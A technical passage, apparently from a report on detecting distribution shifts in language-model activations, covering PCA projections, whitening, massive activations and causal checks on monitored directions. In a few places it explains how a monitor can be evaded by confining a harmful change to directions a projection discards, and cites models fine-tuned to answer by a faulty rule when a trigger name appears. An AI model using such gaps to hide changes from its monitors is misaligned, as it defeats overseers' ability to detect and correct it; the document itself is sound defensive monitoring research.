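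The proof rests on a kind of budget. Let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm rate and let $K=\sqrt n\,\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ be the length of the shift in standard errors of the batch mean. If $\beta_i$ is a test's power against a shift of that length in direction $i$, then over any set of perpendicular directions

$$\sum_i(\beta_i-\alpha)^2\le\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right).$$

With 400 activations and a shift of 0.1 noise units, $K=2$. Someone who knew the direction and sign of the shift could detect it with 64% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. The right-hand side is about 2.5, so no test can reach 50% power in more than 12 perpendicular directions. A test that spread its power evenly over all 4,096 directions could reach at most 7.5% in each, and one based on the distance between the means gets about 5.5%, barely more than the 5% expected from guessing.

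The budget grows very fast with $K$. By $K=4$ it no longer constrains a test in 4,096 dimensions, and the ordinary square-root loss applies instead. Janssen's result therefore matters most for small shifts and short windows, the conditions in which an operator would hope for an early warning.

Janssen concludes that statisticians should find out which alternatives their tests detect best and decide how to distribute power among them. These alternatives aren't always obvious. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Roughly speaking, it is most sensitive to changes in the median, although people use it as a general test for any difference.

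The operator chooses which directions to favour whether the test uses the full space or a projection. With enough data, a full-space test that is weak in some direction will detect a fixed mean shift there, but a test on a projection that discards that direction never will.

### The *Failing Loudly* experiment

How much of a shift survives a given projection has to be measured, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton set the pattern for doing so in *Failing Loudly* (2018). They used two collections of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits (784 numbers per image) and CIFAR-10's photographs (3,072 numbers). They reduced each image to fewer numbers in several ways, then tested for a difference between a shifted test set and unshifted data, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

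Four of the reductions produced 32 numbers per image:

- principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance and here retained about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10;
- a sparse random projection;
- an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it;
- an untrained autoencoder with the same design, which acts as a kind of nonlinear random projection.

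A fifth reduction used the ten class probabilities from an image classifier trained on the original data. Rabanser and colleagues tested each representation with a kernel test, using the MMD and the median heuristic. They also ran a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on every coordinate and split the false-alarm rate between the coordinates.

The ten shift types were three strengths of Gaussian noise; three strengths of rotation, translation and zoom; adversarial perturbations (small changes designed to fool the classifier); removing images from one class; and two combinations of image changes with altered class proportions. Most types affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and each configuration ran on five random splits of the data. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected across both collections.

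| Representation | Kernel test, 100 images | Kernel test, 1,000 | Separate tests, 100 | Separate tests, 1,000 | Separate tests, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 28 | 55 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| PCA | 38 | 55 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Random projection | 31 | 54 | 27 | 55 | 68 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 43 | 61 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Trained autoencoder | 38 | 59 | 38 | 55 | 69 |
| Classifier outputs | 35 | 50 | 47 | 70 | 79 |

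With 100 images, every reduction improved the kernel test. PCA raised detection from 28% on raw pixels to 38%, and the untrained autoencoder raised it to 43%. With 1,000 images, PCA and raw pixels tied at 55%. Rabanser and colleagues were able to run the separate tests on 10,000 images, where raw pixels reached 72% and PCA only 63%. We would expect this pattern if PCA removes noise but also discards part of some shifts, because removing noise helps most when data are scarce and the loss matters more as data accumulate.

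The results for classifier outputs show that the choice of space and the choice of test depend on each other. With separate tests, classifier outputs detected 70% of shifts at 1,000 images, well ahead of everything else. With the kernel test, they detected 50%, the worst result for that test.

These averages also depend on the mix of shifts, so a different but equally reasonable list of ten could have produced a different ranking. With separate tests on classifier outputs and 1,000 images, detection rates ranged from 10% for weak noise to 100% for both combined shifts, with 40% for a removed class and 97% for strong rotations and zooms. Detection also depended on the share of images affected. With 100 images, the same method detected 25% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images and 64% of those that affected all of them.

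The bigger limitation for a safety monitor is that all ten shifts changed the images while the classifier stayed the same, so this experiment doesn't show which projections would preserve the effect of a fine-tune.

#### The domain classifier and harmless shifts

Rabanser and colleagues also tried learning the comparison from the data with a domain classifier, a network trained to tell reference images from new ones. They trained it on half of the data and checked whether it beat chance on the other half. It detected 21% of shifts with 100 images, 51% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000. The low rate with 100 images makes sense, since the method has to split those few images between finding a useful direction and testing it.

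The domain classifier was more useful for judging whether a shift did harm. Rabanser and colleagues took the new images that the classifier most confidently identified as new, obtained their true labels, and measured the original model's accuracy on them. A large drop in accuracy indicates that the shift is harmful. This method requires someone to label images, but only about a hundredth to a thousandth of the whole sample.

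*Failing Loudly* identified two clear cases of harmless shift. The first used COIL-100, which contains pictures of objects from all sides. When the reference images covered angles from 0 to 175 degrees and the new images covered 180 to 355 degrees, the tests found an obvious shift, but the model's accuracy didn't suffer. The tests also detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which people treat as a random split. Sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$. This shift made no practical difference, so an operator who treated every alarm as a fault would have wasted time on it.

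#### What the method does not guard against

Rabanser and colleagues concede that it is "trivial to construct" shifts that disappear after dimensionality reduction, because many inputs map to the same reduced point. They speculate that such shifts are "exceedingly unlikely" unless someone designs them, and say that their method does not defend against worst-case attacks. Anyone who knows which directions a monitor discards, and can influence the activations, can try to confine a harmful change to those directions.

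Their speculation seems reasonable for shifts that disappear completely, but it is less reassuring about shifts that mostly disappear. By the break-even rule, a projection from 4,096 dimensions to 64 does harm once it discards seven-eighths of the squared shift, and it normally discards at least that much of a shift in a random direction.

### Replications and later tests

At the e-commerce company Trendyol, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*) repeated part of the experiment, re-running the kernel test on raw pixels and the separate tests on raw pixels and on random projections. Across sample sizes, their detection rates differed from the originals by three to five percentage points on average. At 1,000 images, the kernel result matched to within one point, but the random projection result was about 14 points lower than the original, and they could not fully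 explain why.

The same replication shows how a projection can lose signal. When Gaussian noise affected every image, the separate tests on raw pixels typically detected it with 50 images and the kernel test with 1,000. The separate tests on 32 random projections needed 10,000. This is probably because weak noise stands out in a pixel that is almost always black, but not in a weighted sum of many pixels that already varies from image to image.

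Mixing coordinates can also reveal a change. Pullu and colleagues tested synthetic data streams in which the features kept their distribution while their relation to a label changed. Separate tests on each coordinate missed the change entirely in two of the five families of streams. Tests on random combinations of the coordinates caught it in all five when comparing the first half of each stream with the second, because a changed correlation alters the distribution of a sum. But these streams had only two to nine features, so 32 random combinations would normally discard nothing, and the results don't show how well the tests work when a projection does discard information.

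For text, Kaleche deformed real streams of sentence embeddings, vectors that represent whole sentences. Some deformations were designed to go undetected by the mean, the covariance, a nearest-neighbour density measure and a fourth-moment statistic. All four missed them, but a kernel test detected them when its bandwidth was close to the spatial size of the change. Across 26 measurements, the median best bandwidth was 1.12 times that size. A kernel test can therefore detect changes that a short list of summary statistics discards, provided the operator has some idea of the changes' spatial size.

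The most direct follow-ups come from medical imaging, and they qualify the finding that classifier outputs work best. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta et al., 2024) compared tests on a diagnostic model's outputs with kernel tests on image features reduced to 32 principal components. The output tests were better at detecting changes in how common a disease was. However, they caught fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of female patients in chest X-rays, and, using 250 exams, only 25% of changes in the mix of mammography scanners. The feature tests caught at least 80% of those scanner changes, except when the features came from a network with random weights.

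That exception is notable because an untrained network did best among the kernel tests in *Failing Loudly*. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that tests on features from networks trained without labels detected, on average, 85% of the changes in patient sex with 250 images. Features from the diagnostic model did worse, probably because its training encouraged it to ignore whatever was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The researchers kept 32 components each time, so these differences come from the representation, not the number of dimensions.

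Combining the output and feature tests worked best overall, detecting more than 80% of nearly every type of shift with 1,000 images. Earlier studies don't all agree about features. Roschewitz and colleagues cite a 2024 study of eye-disease models by Koch and others in which kernel tests were less accurate than tests on classifier outputs. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital records, benchmarked random projection, PCA and other reductions on synthetic shifts and also settled on a classifier's outputs, which it paired with the MMD.

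Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, show exactly what a test on outputs can miss. They took two chest X-ray classifiers whose final layer computes its scores from 1,024 internal features. Five of those scores were of interest. If $W$ is the $5\times1{,}024$ matrix that produces them, then 1,019 of the 1,024 dimensions have no effect on them. To obtain a shift in those dimensions, Badea and colleagues started with a direction $v$ and removed the part that $W$ could read:

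$$v_{\text{null}}=v-W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}Wv,$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse. Adding any multiple of $v_{\text{null}}$ to the features leaves all five scores unchanged. They applied three sizes of this shift to each classifier. Kernel tests on 64 principal components detected all six shifts, and kernel tests on the five scores detected none.

The output test was correct, in one sense, to raise no alarm, since the change that the PCA test detected had not affected the predictions. Across 30 more ordinary image changes, such as blur and altered brightness, the PCA test raised alarms 97% of the time and the output test 52%, but neither of two PCA-based measures predicted the rise in the classifiers' probability errors better than guessing the average. A PCA-based measure was the best predictor of other kinds of harm, including the loss of ability to rank sick patients above healthy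 ones.

PCA also had an advantage in detecting the six invisible shifts. Badea and colleagues chose the leading principal component as their starting direction $v$, so much of each shift probably lay within the 64 components the test kept. Both tests could have missed a shift that started from a low-variance direction.

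## Whether the directions of greatest variance are the ones to watch

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to choose which directions a projection keeps. It ranks directions by how much the reference sample varies along them:

1. Subtract the mean activation $\mu$ from every activation in the reference sample.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
3. Find the perpendicular directions $u_1,\dots,u_d$ along which the activations are uncorrelated. These are the principal components, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$.
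4. Sort the components by variance and keep the first $k$, or enough of them to reach a chosen share of the total variance, such as 95%.

PCA suits compression well because no other projection onto $k$ directions reconstructs the reference activations with a smaller average squared error. But a monitor needs the kept components to capture the change, and PCA does not ensure this because it is fitted to a reference sample from before the change. Keeping only the top components therefore means assuming that a harmful change will move activations along the directions in which normal activations already vary most.

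There is a statistical reason to doubt this. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over components:

$$D(x)^2=\sum_i\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the displacement of $x$ from the mean along component $i$. Because each term is divided by $\lambda_i$, a shift of a given length is hardest to detect along the components that PCA ranks highest. In a test that doesn't rescale the data, the break-even rule implies that PCA helps only when nearly the whole shift lies in the components it keeps.

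PCA does have practical advantages. The covariance matrix of 64 components has 2,080 distinct entries instead of 8.4 million, so an operator can estimate it from far fewer activations. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies PCA before computing Mahalanobis distances for game-playing agents, mainly to save computation.

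### Small components in image networks

Two studies from 2020 tested the assumption on image networks. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) used EfficientNet-B4, a network trained to classify everyday photographs, to find defects in manufactured goods. They recorded its features at nine levels for defect-free pictures in 15 categories, such as screws and pills, and scored new pictures by their Mahalanobis distance. They repeated the scoring using only the largest or only the smallest principal components. The table gives the AUROC for three levels and for the sum of the scores from all nine.

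| Components kept | Level 5 | Level 7 | Level 9 | All levels summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.821 | 0.967 | 0.931 | 0.948 |
| Largest, holding 99% of variance | 0.762 | 0.934 | 0.913 | 0.896 |
| Largest, holding 95% | 0.666 | 0.871 | 0.886 | 0.822 |
| Smallest, holding 1% | 0.825 | 0.961 | 0.933 | 0.956 |
| Smallest, holding 0.1% | 0.787 | 0.945 | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Smallest, holding 0.01% | 0.723 | 0.896 | 0.863 | 0.940 |

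At level 7, dropping the lowest-variance components, which together held 1% of the variance, raised the chance of ranking a normal picture as more anomalous than a defective one from 3.3% to 6.6%. When only those components were kept, the chance stayed close to 3.3%. An even smaller set, averaging 15.6 of the 272 dimensions and holding 0.01% of the variance, did better than the components that held 95%.

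Rippel and colleagues' explanation is that the network learned features for all kinds of objects, and many of those features barely vary among pictures of intact screws. A scratch can change them, and because they normally vary little, even a small change stands out. The same could happen in a language model. If a model almost never helps with harmful requests, the direction that marks such help will have little variance in the reference sample, and PCA will rank it low.

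Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the components that a network needs for its task with the ones that reveal anomalies. Their network sorts small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 collection) and has 512 final features. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy on all 512 principal components and on the first nine alone, but only 20.5% on the other 503. Yet the Mahalanobis distance detected pictures of house numbers, which the network had never seen, with an AUROC of 0.939 whether it used all 512 components or only those 503. A version that measured distance from the nearest class average reached 0.881 on the first nine components and 0.941 on the rest.

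This result also counts against relying on the small components. They helped detect unusual inputs but contributed little to the network's decisions, so a change along them may have no effect on behaviour. Both studies looked for unusual pictures given to an unchanged network, which is a different problem from finding a change in the network itself.

### Scoring what PCA leaves out

Some detectors score only the part of a feature vector that PCA would discard. In *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022) project the features onto the top components, map them back to the original space, and use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. For a centred feature vector $x$ and projection $P$, this is $\lVert x-Px\rVert$. In one of their networks, 29 of 512 dimensions held 99.5% of the variance in the final features. The score reached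 an average AUROC of 0.984 on the defect benchmark used by Rippel and colleagues, whose main result was 0.958 with a different network.

In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) show when such a score works. They kept a 1,000-dimensional principal subspace of an image classifier's features and measured the length of each feature vector's residual, the part outside that subspace. The table covers four sets of images that belong to none of the classifier's classes.

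| Unfamiliar pictures | Average residual length | AUROC of the residual score |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 8.16 | 0.977 |
| ImageNet-O (chosen to fool detectors) | 5.16 | 0.816 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 5.04 | 0.806 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 4.65 | 0.768 |

The residual score did best on the pictures that moved furthest out of the principal subspace. Wang and colleagues' full method, ViM, rescales the length of the residual and appends it to the classifier's outputs as the score of an extra class for unfamiliar pictures. Its average AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.841 for the residual alone and 0.785 for a score based only on the outputs.

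A residual score ignores the top components, so it can't detect a shift that lies entirely within them. Its performance also depends on the layer. For the same network and the same unfamiliar images, Ndiour and colleagues' score had an AUROC of 0.967 at the final layer but 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, at a middle layer. The middle layer needed 239 of its 256 dimensions to hold 99.5% of the variance, which probably left too few residual directions. Replacing PCA with a version that can fit curved surfaces raised the middle layer's AUROC to 0.924, so curvature probably contributed to the poor result too.

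### A few enormous coordinates

In language models, the directions of greatest variance often reflect a quirk of the architecture. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five of 768 coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, dominated common measures of similarity between activations in four early models, including GPT-2 and BERT. After they removed one coordinate from the last layer of XLNet, the original similarities explained only 3% of the variation in the new ones. The rogue dimensions were not the coordinates that most affected the models' predictions when set to zero one at a time. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with punctuation and with a word's position in the text.

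*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a related phenomenon in Llama-2-7B, where two coordinates reach values of up to about 2,600 while the median magnitude is 0.2. This happens only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. These massive activations appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Setting four of them to zero ruined the model's performance, but fixing them at their average values made almost no difference. Performance therefore depends on these activations being large, but little on how they vary.

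A coordinate can have high variance even if it takes a large, nearly constant value at only some tokens. If it is 2,557 at one token in a thousand and near 0 at the rest, its variance is about 6,500. The value also varies between texts. Sun and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 141 for the largest massive activation, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for ordinary activations.

The problem persists in newer models. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call massive activations pervasive and trace them to a single triggering channel that is fixed for each model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token reduced that component's share from 97% to 3%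 in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Dropping the first token is therefore worth trying, but the operator has to check that it reduces the share in the model being monitored.

#### What one coordinate does to a test

Suppose a monitor compares the mean of the reference sample with the mean of a new window. One coordinate has variance 10,000, the other 4,095 have variance 1, and all are uncorrelated. The noise in the squared distance between the two means is proportional to

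$$\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}=\sqrt{10{,}000^2+4{,}095}\approx10{,}000.$$

If every coordinate had variance 1, the result would be $\sqrt{4{,}096}=64$. A single coordinate has made the test about 156 times noisier, so detecting a shift of 1 along any of the other coordinates with 80% power would require roughly 75,000 activations per batch instead of 460.

The participation ratio in this example is about 2, which indicates a very low effective dimension. The test still has little power, because the square-root law measures a shift relative to the variance of the dominant directions. PCA would make matters worse. The large coordinate holds 71% of the total variance, so an operator who kept enough components to reach 70% would keep that coordinate and discard the other 4,095.

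The example is also mild, since 71% is near the bottom of the range Delisle and Tan measured. If the coordinate's share were 97%, the noise would rise about 2,000-fold. A Gaussian-kernel test depends on the same distances, so it also performs worse, though less predictably, because the kernel limits how much a single large distance counts.

One solution is to remove the largest coordinates. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to users who disclose suicidal thoughts, masks the five coordinates with the largest average magnitude at each layer before computing a direction associated with refusal. Masking is simple, but it adds those coordinates to the directions already discarded, so monitoring in the masked space would miss a change that erased a massive activation. According to Sun and colleagues' results, though, such a change would ruin the model's output and so be obvious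 anyway.

### Whitening and its price

Whitening shrinks the dominant coordinates without discarding any direction. It replaces each activation $x$ with

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu),$$

after which ordinary distances between activations equal Mahalanobis distances between the originals. In the example, whitening divides the large coordinate by 100 and leaves the rest alone. The noise falls back to 64, and 460 activations are again enough to detect a shift of 1 along an ordinary coordinate.

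Standardisation takes less computation than full whitening because it divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it corrected for rogue dimensions and brought word similarity scores closer to human judgements. It works there because the problem lies in single coordinates. The table gives Rippel and colleagues' AUROC by level, which shows how much more full whitening can add when features are correlated.

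| Level | Plain distance from the mean | Standardised | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.445 | 0.516 | 0.603 |
| 3 | 0.581 | 0.592 | 0.711 |
| 5 | 0.626 | 0.661 | 0.821 |
| 7 | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.967 |
| 9 | 0.833 | 0.878 | 0.931 |

At level 7, standardising the features raised the AUROC by only 0.022, and accounting for correlations raised it by another 0.116. How distance was scaled mattered about as much as the layer, since level 5 with the Mahalanobis distance nearly matched level 7 with plain distance.

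#### Estimating the covariance

Whitening requires an estimate of the covariance matrix. Even when the reference sample is large enough to make that estimate invertible, the result can be misleading.

Suppose the reference sample contains 8,192 activations with 4,096 coordinates, all truly uncorrelated and with variance 1. By chance, the sample will vary less than this along some directions. The smallest estimated variance will be about 0.09, so whitening will exaggerate how far new activations lie from the mean along that direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation from the same distribution should average 4,096. With the estimated covariance it averages about 8,200, while the reference activations themselves still average about 4,096. The theoretical threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.3% is about 4,350, so virtually every new activation would raise an alarm.

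Rippel and colleagues encountered this problem when they set thresholds from the theoretical distribution. With a smaller network and the original training pictures, a target false-alarm rate of 0.3% produced an actual rate of 99.8%. They then enlarged the training sets with altered copies of the pictures. With a target of 4.6%, the actual rate was still 19.3% on all features and 10.1% on the components holding 99% of the variance. It was furthest from the target, at 29.8%, on the smallest components, even though these had worked well for ranking pictures.

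An operator can avoid the worst of this by setting the threshold on reference activations that were not used to estimate the covariance. A permutation test needs the same separation. If the operator computes the whitening from the same reference sample that the test compares with the new window, the reference activations will look more tightly clustered than the new ones even when nothing has changed. The two batches are then not exchangeable, so the test no longer controls its false-alarm rate.

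The standard way to stabilise the estimate is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma+\rho\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I.$$

The number $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance. With $\rho=0$ the formula gives full whitening, and with $\rho=1$ it gives plain distance up to a constant. Values in between prevent any direction's variance from falling below $\rho$ times the average, so the matrix always has an inverse. Rippel and colleagues used a formula by Ledoit and Wolf that chooses $\rho$ to minimise the expected squared error of the estimated matrix, without considering how well the resulting distance detects harmful changes.

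Massive activations also interfere with shrinkage because they inflate the average variance. If one coordinate holds 97% of the variance and the typical variance elsewhere is 1, the average over 4,096 coordinates is about 33. With $\rho=0.1$, the formula assigns a variance of 4.2 to a direction whose true variance is 1, and 3.3 to a direction whose true variance is 0.01. Because these estimates are so close, most of the whitening is undone. Removing the largest coordinates before shrinking avoids this.

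#### Amplified noise and contaminated samples

Even with a perfect covariance estimate, whitening gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as any other. Such a direction may contain little besides rounding error, so a harmless change of hardware or number format could look like a large shift. Shrinkage limits this effect, but it also reduces sensitivity to the small, real changes that made the low-variance components useful in the image studies.

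A contaminated reference sample causes the opposite problem. Unusual activations in the sample inflate the estimated variance along their direction, which makes later activations of the same kind look normal. Zhang and colleagues address this by estimating the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered subset of activations. When some of the reference data were abnormal, their method performed as well as or better than the ordinary estimate.

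### What a choice of scale assumes

Monitoring with Euclidean distance assumes that a change matters in proportion to its length, while whitening the activations first assumes that it matters in proportion to how unusual that length is for its direction. The two methods can rank the same pair of inputs in opposite orders, because a long displacement along a high-variance direction can have a smaller Mahalanobis distance than a short one along a low-variance direction.

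Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove how far such reversals can go. They study detectors that flag points where the reference distribution has low probability density. Their starting principle is that an invertible change of representation loses no information, so with unlimited data it shouldn't change which points count as anomalies. But it does change densities. If an invertible map $f$ stretches the space around $x$, the points there spread out and the density falls:

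$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x))=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{\lvert\det J_f(x)\rvert},$$

where the determinant of $J_f$, the matrix of derivatives of $f$, measures how much $f$ stretches volumes near $x$. Whitening stretches the space equally everywhere, so it preserves the order of the densities. A nonlinear map can change the order.

Le Lan and Dinh show that, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, you can construct an invertible map that makes every point's new density equal to its score by stretching only one coordinate. Whoever chooses the representation can therefore rank the points by density in any order. They also show that in two or more dimensions an invertible map can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. So even requiring a particular distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't determine which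 points are anomalies. Both results assume the density is known perfectly, so more data would not help.

Le Lan and Dinh answer the objection that nobody would choose such a contrived map by noting that representations often come from processes that nobody designed for anomaly detection, such as the settings of a camera. The same is true of a language model's layers, which are trained to predict text. That training gives no reason to expect dangerous inputs to fall in regions of low density.

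An invertible map affects a two-sample test less. It cannot create or remove a difference between two distributions, so a Gaussian-kernel test with enough data will detect any difference in either representation. But the map changes how much data the test needs. In the earlier example, whitening reduced this from roughly 75,000 activations per batch to 460.

Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating the assumption, for example by comparing the density of normal data with the density of a "background" distribution, which represents a guess about anomalies. The ratio of the two densities stays the same under any invertible map. But someone has to supply the guess, and for a language model that means finding out which directions affect behaviour and which ones harmful changes occur along.

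### Variance and behaviour in language models

For next-token prediction, the directions of greatest variance can be nearly irrelevant. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of the smallest GPT-2, two directions hold 90% of the variance, and removing the variation along them did not worsen the model's predictions. Keeping only the top 32 directions, which hold 99% of the variance, raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 29 to 269.

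Quemy also nudged the final activations by a fixed distance along different directions and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Nudges along the eight directions of greatest variance produced an average divergence of 0.12, compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for directions chosen for their effect on the output. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) similarly reports that keeping only eight directions in GPT-2's middle layers, which held about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

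GPT-2 is an extreme case. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models Quemy tested, variance was spread across more directions, and keeping the top 32 principal components did about as well as keeping the 32 directions that most affected the output. Both choices still badly damaged the models, because every model needed 70% to 90% of its dimensions to predict text almost normally.

Predicting all kinds of text is much more demanding than detecting most of what a safety monitor looks for. Quemy could read GPT-2's uncertainty about the next token from about six coordinates, but needed hundreds for the model's full predictions. A safety-relevant behaviour could likewise occupy only a few directions, which might have high or low variance.

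*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares activations while models play several hundred roles and finds a fairly low-dimensional space of personas, in which 4 to 19 components explain 70% of the variation between roles. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components explain 19.4% to 33.6% of all activation variance in three models. PCA would therefore probably keep a good part of a change in persona.

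Harmful requests can also show up in the top components. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) ranks directions by their variance on normal prompts and scores new prompts by the angle of their activations. In all six small models it tests, detection works best with only the top ten directions, about 1% of the total, and gets steadily worse as more are added. Rippel and colleagues found the reverse for defects. One possible reason for the difference is that an angle, unlike the Mahalanobis distance, gives no extra weight to small changes in low-variance directions, so those directions mostly add noise. Harmful prompts also differ from normal ones in subject matter, which probably accounts for much of the ordinary variation between prompts. Detecting them doesn't show that PCA would preserve a change in how the model responds to the same prompt.

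Other results are less favourable to PCA. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) plots harmful and benign prompts along the top components of several chat models' final layers. In Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a model with strong safety training, no straight boundary separates them along the top two or three. Three components are too few to establish the paper's conclusion that this model does not represent safety as a linear concept, since the relevant direction could be among the thousands it left out. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removes components one at a time and finds that the top one mainly controls the format of a response, so a monitor of that component would raise alarms when users began asking for bulleted lists.

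The number of components also matters. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives models sequences generated by a hidden process and looks in the models' activations for the correct probabilities of the hidden states. The top 64 to 128 components contain most of this information. Smaller sets capture the least of it in the middle layers, where it is spread over more directions.

The rank of a safety direction by variance also depends on the mix of prompts in the reference sample. If the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ by $m$ along one direction, and a fraction $p$ of the prompts are harmful, the difference contributes $p(1-p)m^2$ to the variance along that direction. In a research dataset that is half harmful, this is $0.25m^2$. In live traffic with 1% harmful prompts, it is about $0.01m^2$, or 25 times less. A direction that ranks first in the research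 dataset can therefore rank much lower in the traffic that a monitor uses as its reference. Operators can check how much of the safety direction PCA keeps by fitting PCA to their own reference traffic, taking the difference between the average activations for known harmful and harmless behaviour, and computing what fraction of its squared length lies in the kept components.

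## What it means for a monitored space to be faithful

A projection can keep the whole of a safety direction and still make a poor monitored space. The direction may respond to a prompt's topic as strongly as to the model's behaviour, or the model may compute its answers without using it. Faithfulness therefore has three requirements:

- Retention: a harmful change in behaviour leaves a trace in the space.
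- Relevance: alarms accompany changes in behaviour, and not changes in topic, style or difficulty.
- Use: the model's computation depends on the directions in the space.

A monitored space needs retention because a shift in discarded information would raise no alarm, and relevance because an alarm could otherwise reflect a shift that doesn't matter. The need for use is less obvious, since a direction that the model ignores can still predict what the model will do. But that prediction relies on a correlation that a change to the model can break.

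### A network with three hidden units

A toy network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, makes this concrete. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h=(x,0,x)$, and outputs

$$y=2h_2+h_3=x.$$

The rest of the network doesn't use $h_1$, but $h_1$ always equals the output and so predicts it perfectly. Suppose a fine-tune alters the first layer so that $h_2$ becomes $x/2$. The output doubles to $2x$, but $h_1$ and $h_3$ keep their old values, so a monitor of either one would miss the change. A monitor of $h_2$ would detect it immediately, but PCA fitted to the original network's activations would have discarded $h_2$ because it never varied. If a fine-tune altered only $h_1$, a monitor of $h_1$ would raise an alarm even though the output had not changed.

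The requirement of use therefore has to cover directions like $h_2$, which could affect the output but normally don't. Makelov and colleagues call such directions dormant and directions like $h_1$ causally disconnected.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers check use by changing an activation and observing what the model does. For an activation $x$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, there are three common interventions:

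- Ablation removes the variation along the direction, replacing $x$ with $x-\left(v^\top(x-\mu)\right)v$, where $\mu$ is the average activation.
- Steering pushes the activation along the direction, replacing $x$ with $x+\alpha v$ for some chosen $\alpha$.
- Patching gives prompt B the value that prompt A had along the direction, replacing $x_B$ with $x_B+(v^\top x_A-v^\top x_B)\,v$.

If ablating a direction changes the behaviour, the behaviour depends on that direction. The direction may still matter when ablation changes nothing, because models sometimes have backup components that become active when another part fails. With steering, a dormant direction can pass the test, because a large $\alpha$ can push the activation to values that the model never produces by itself.

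These checks matter because good prediction doesn't imply a causal role. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and by a faulty rule when it contained Bob. They trained several kinds of linear probes, which are classifiers that predict an answer from the activations, and used the probes' outputs as features for an anomaly detector. Detectors built on logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis reached average AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.95, compared with 0.93 for difference-in-means, which uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. But the difference-in-means directions had a much larger causal effect on the models' outputs than the other two, so an operator who chose a space by AUROC alone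 would have picked the less influential directions.

### How patching can mislead

Makelov and colleagues found that patching can make an unused direction look important, even though it seems safer than steering because it uses values that the model really produced. In the toy network, suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from an input of 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ turns the hidden values $(1,0,1)$ into $(3,2,1)$, so the output also becomes $2\times2+1=5$. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only in $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output. The patch changes the output by carrying that difference into $h_2$, which does affect the output but has the same value for every input when the network runs normally.

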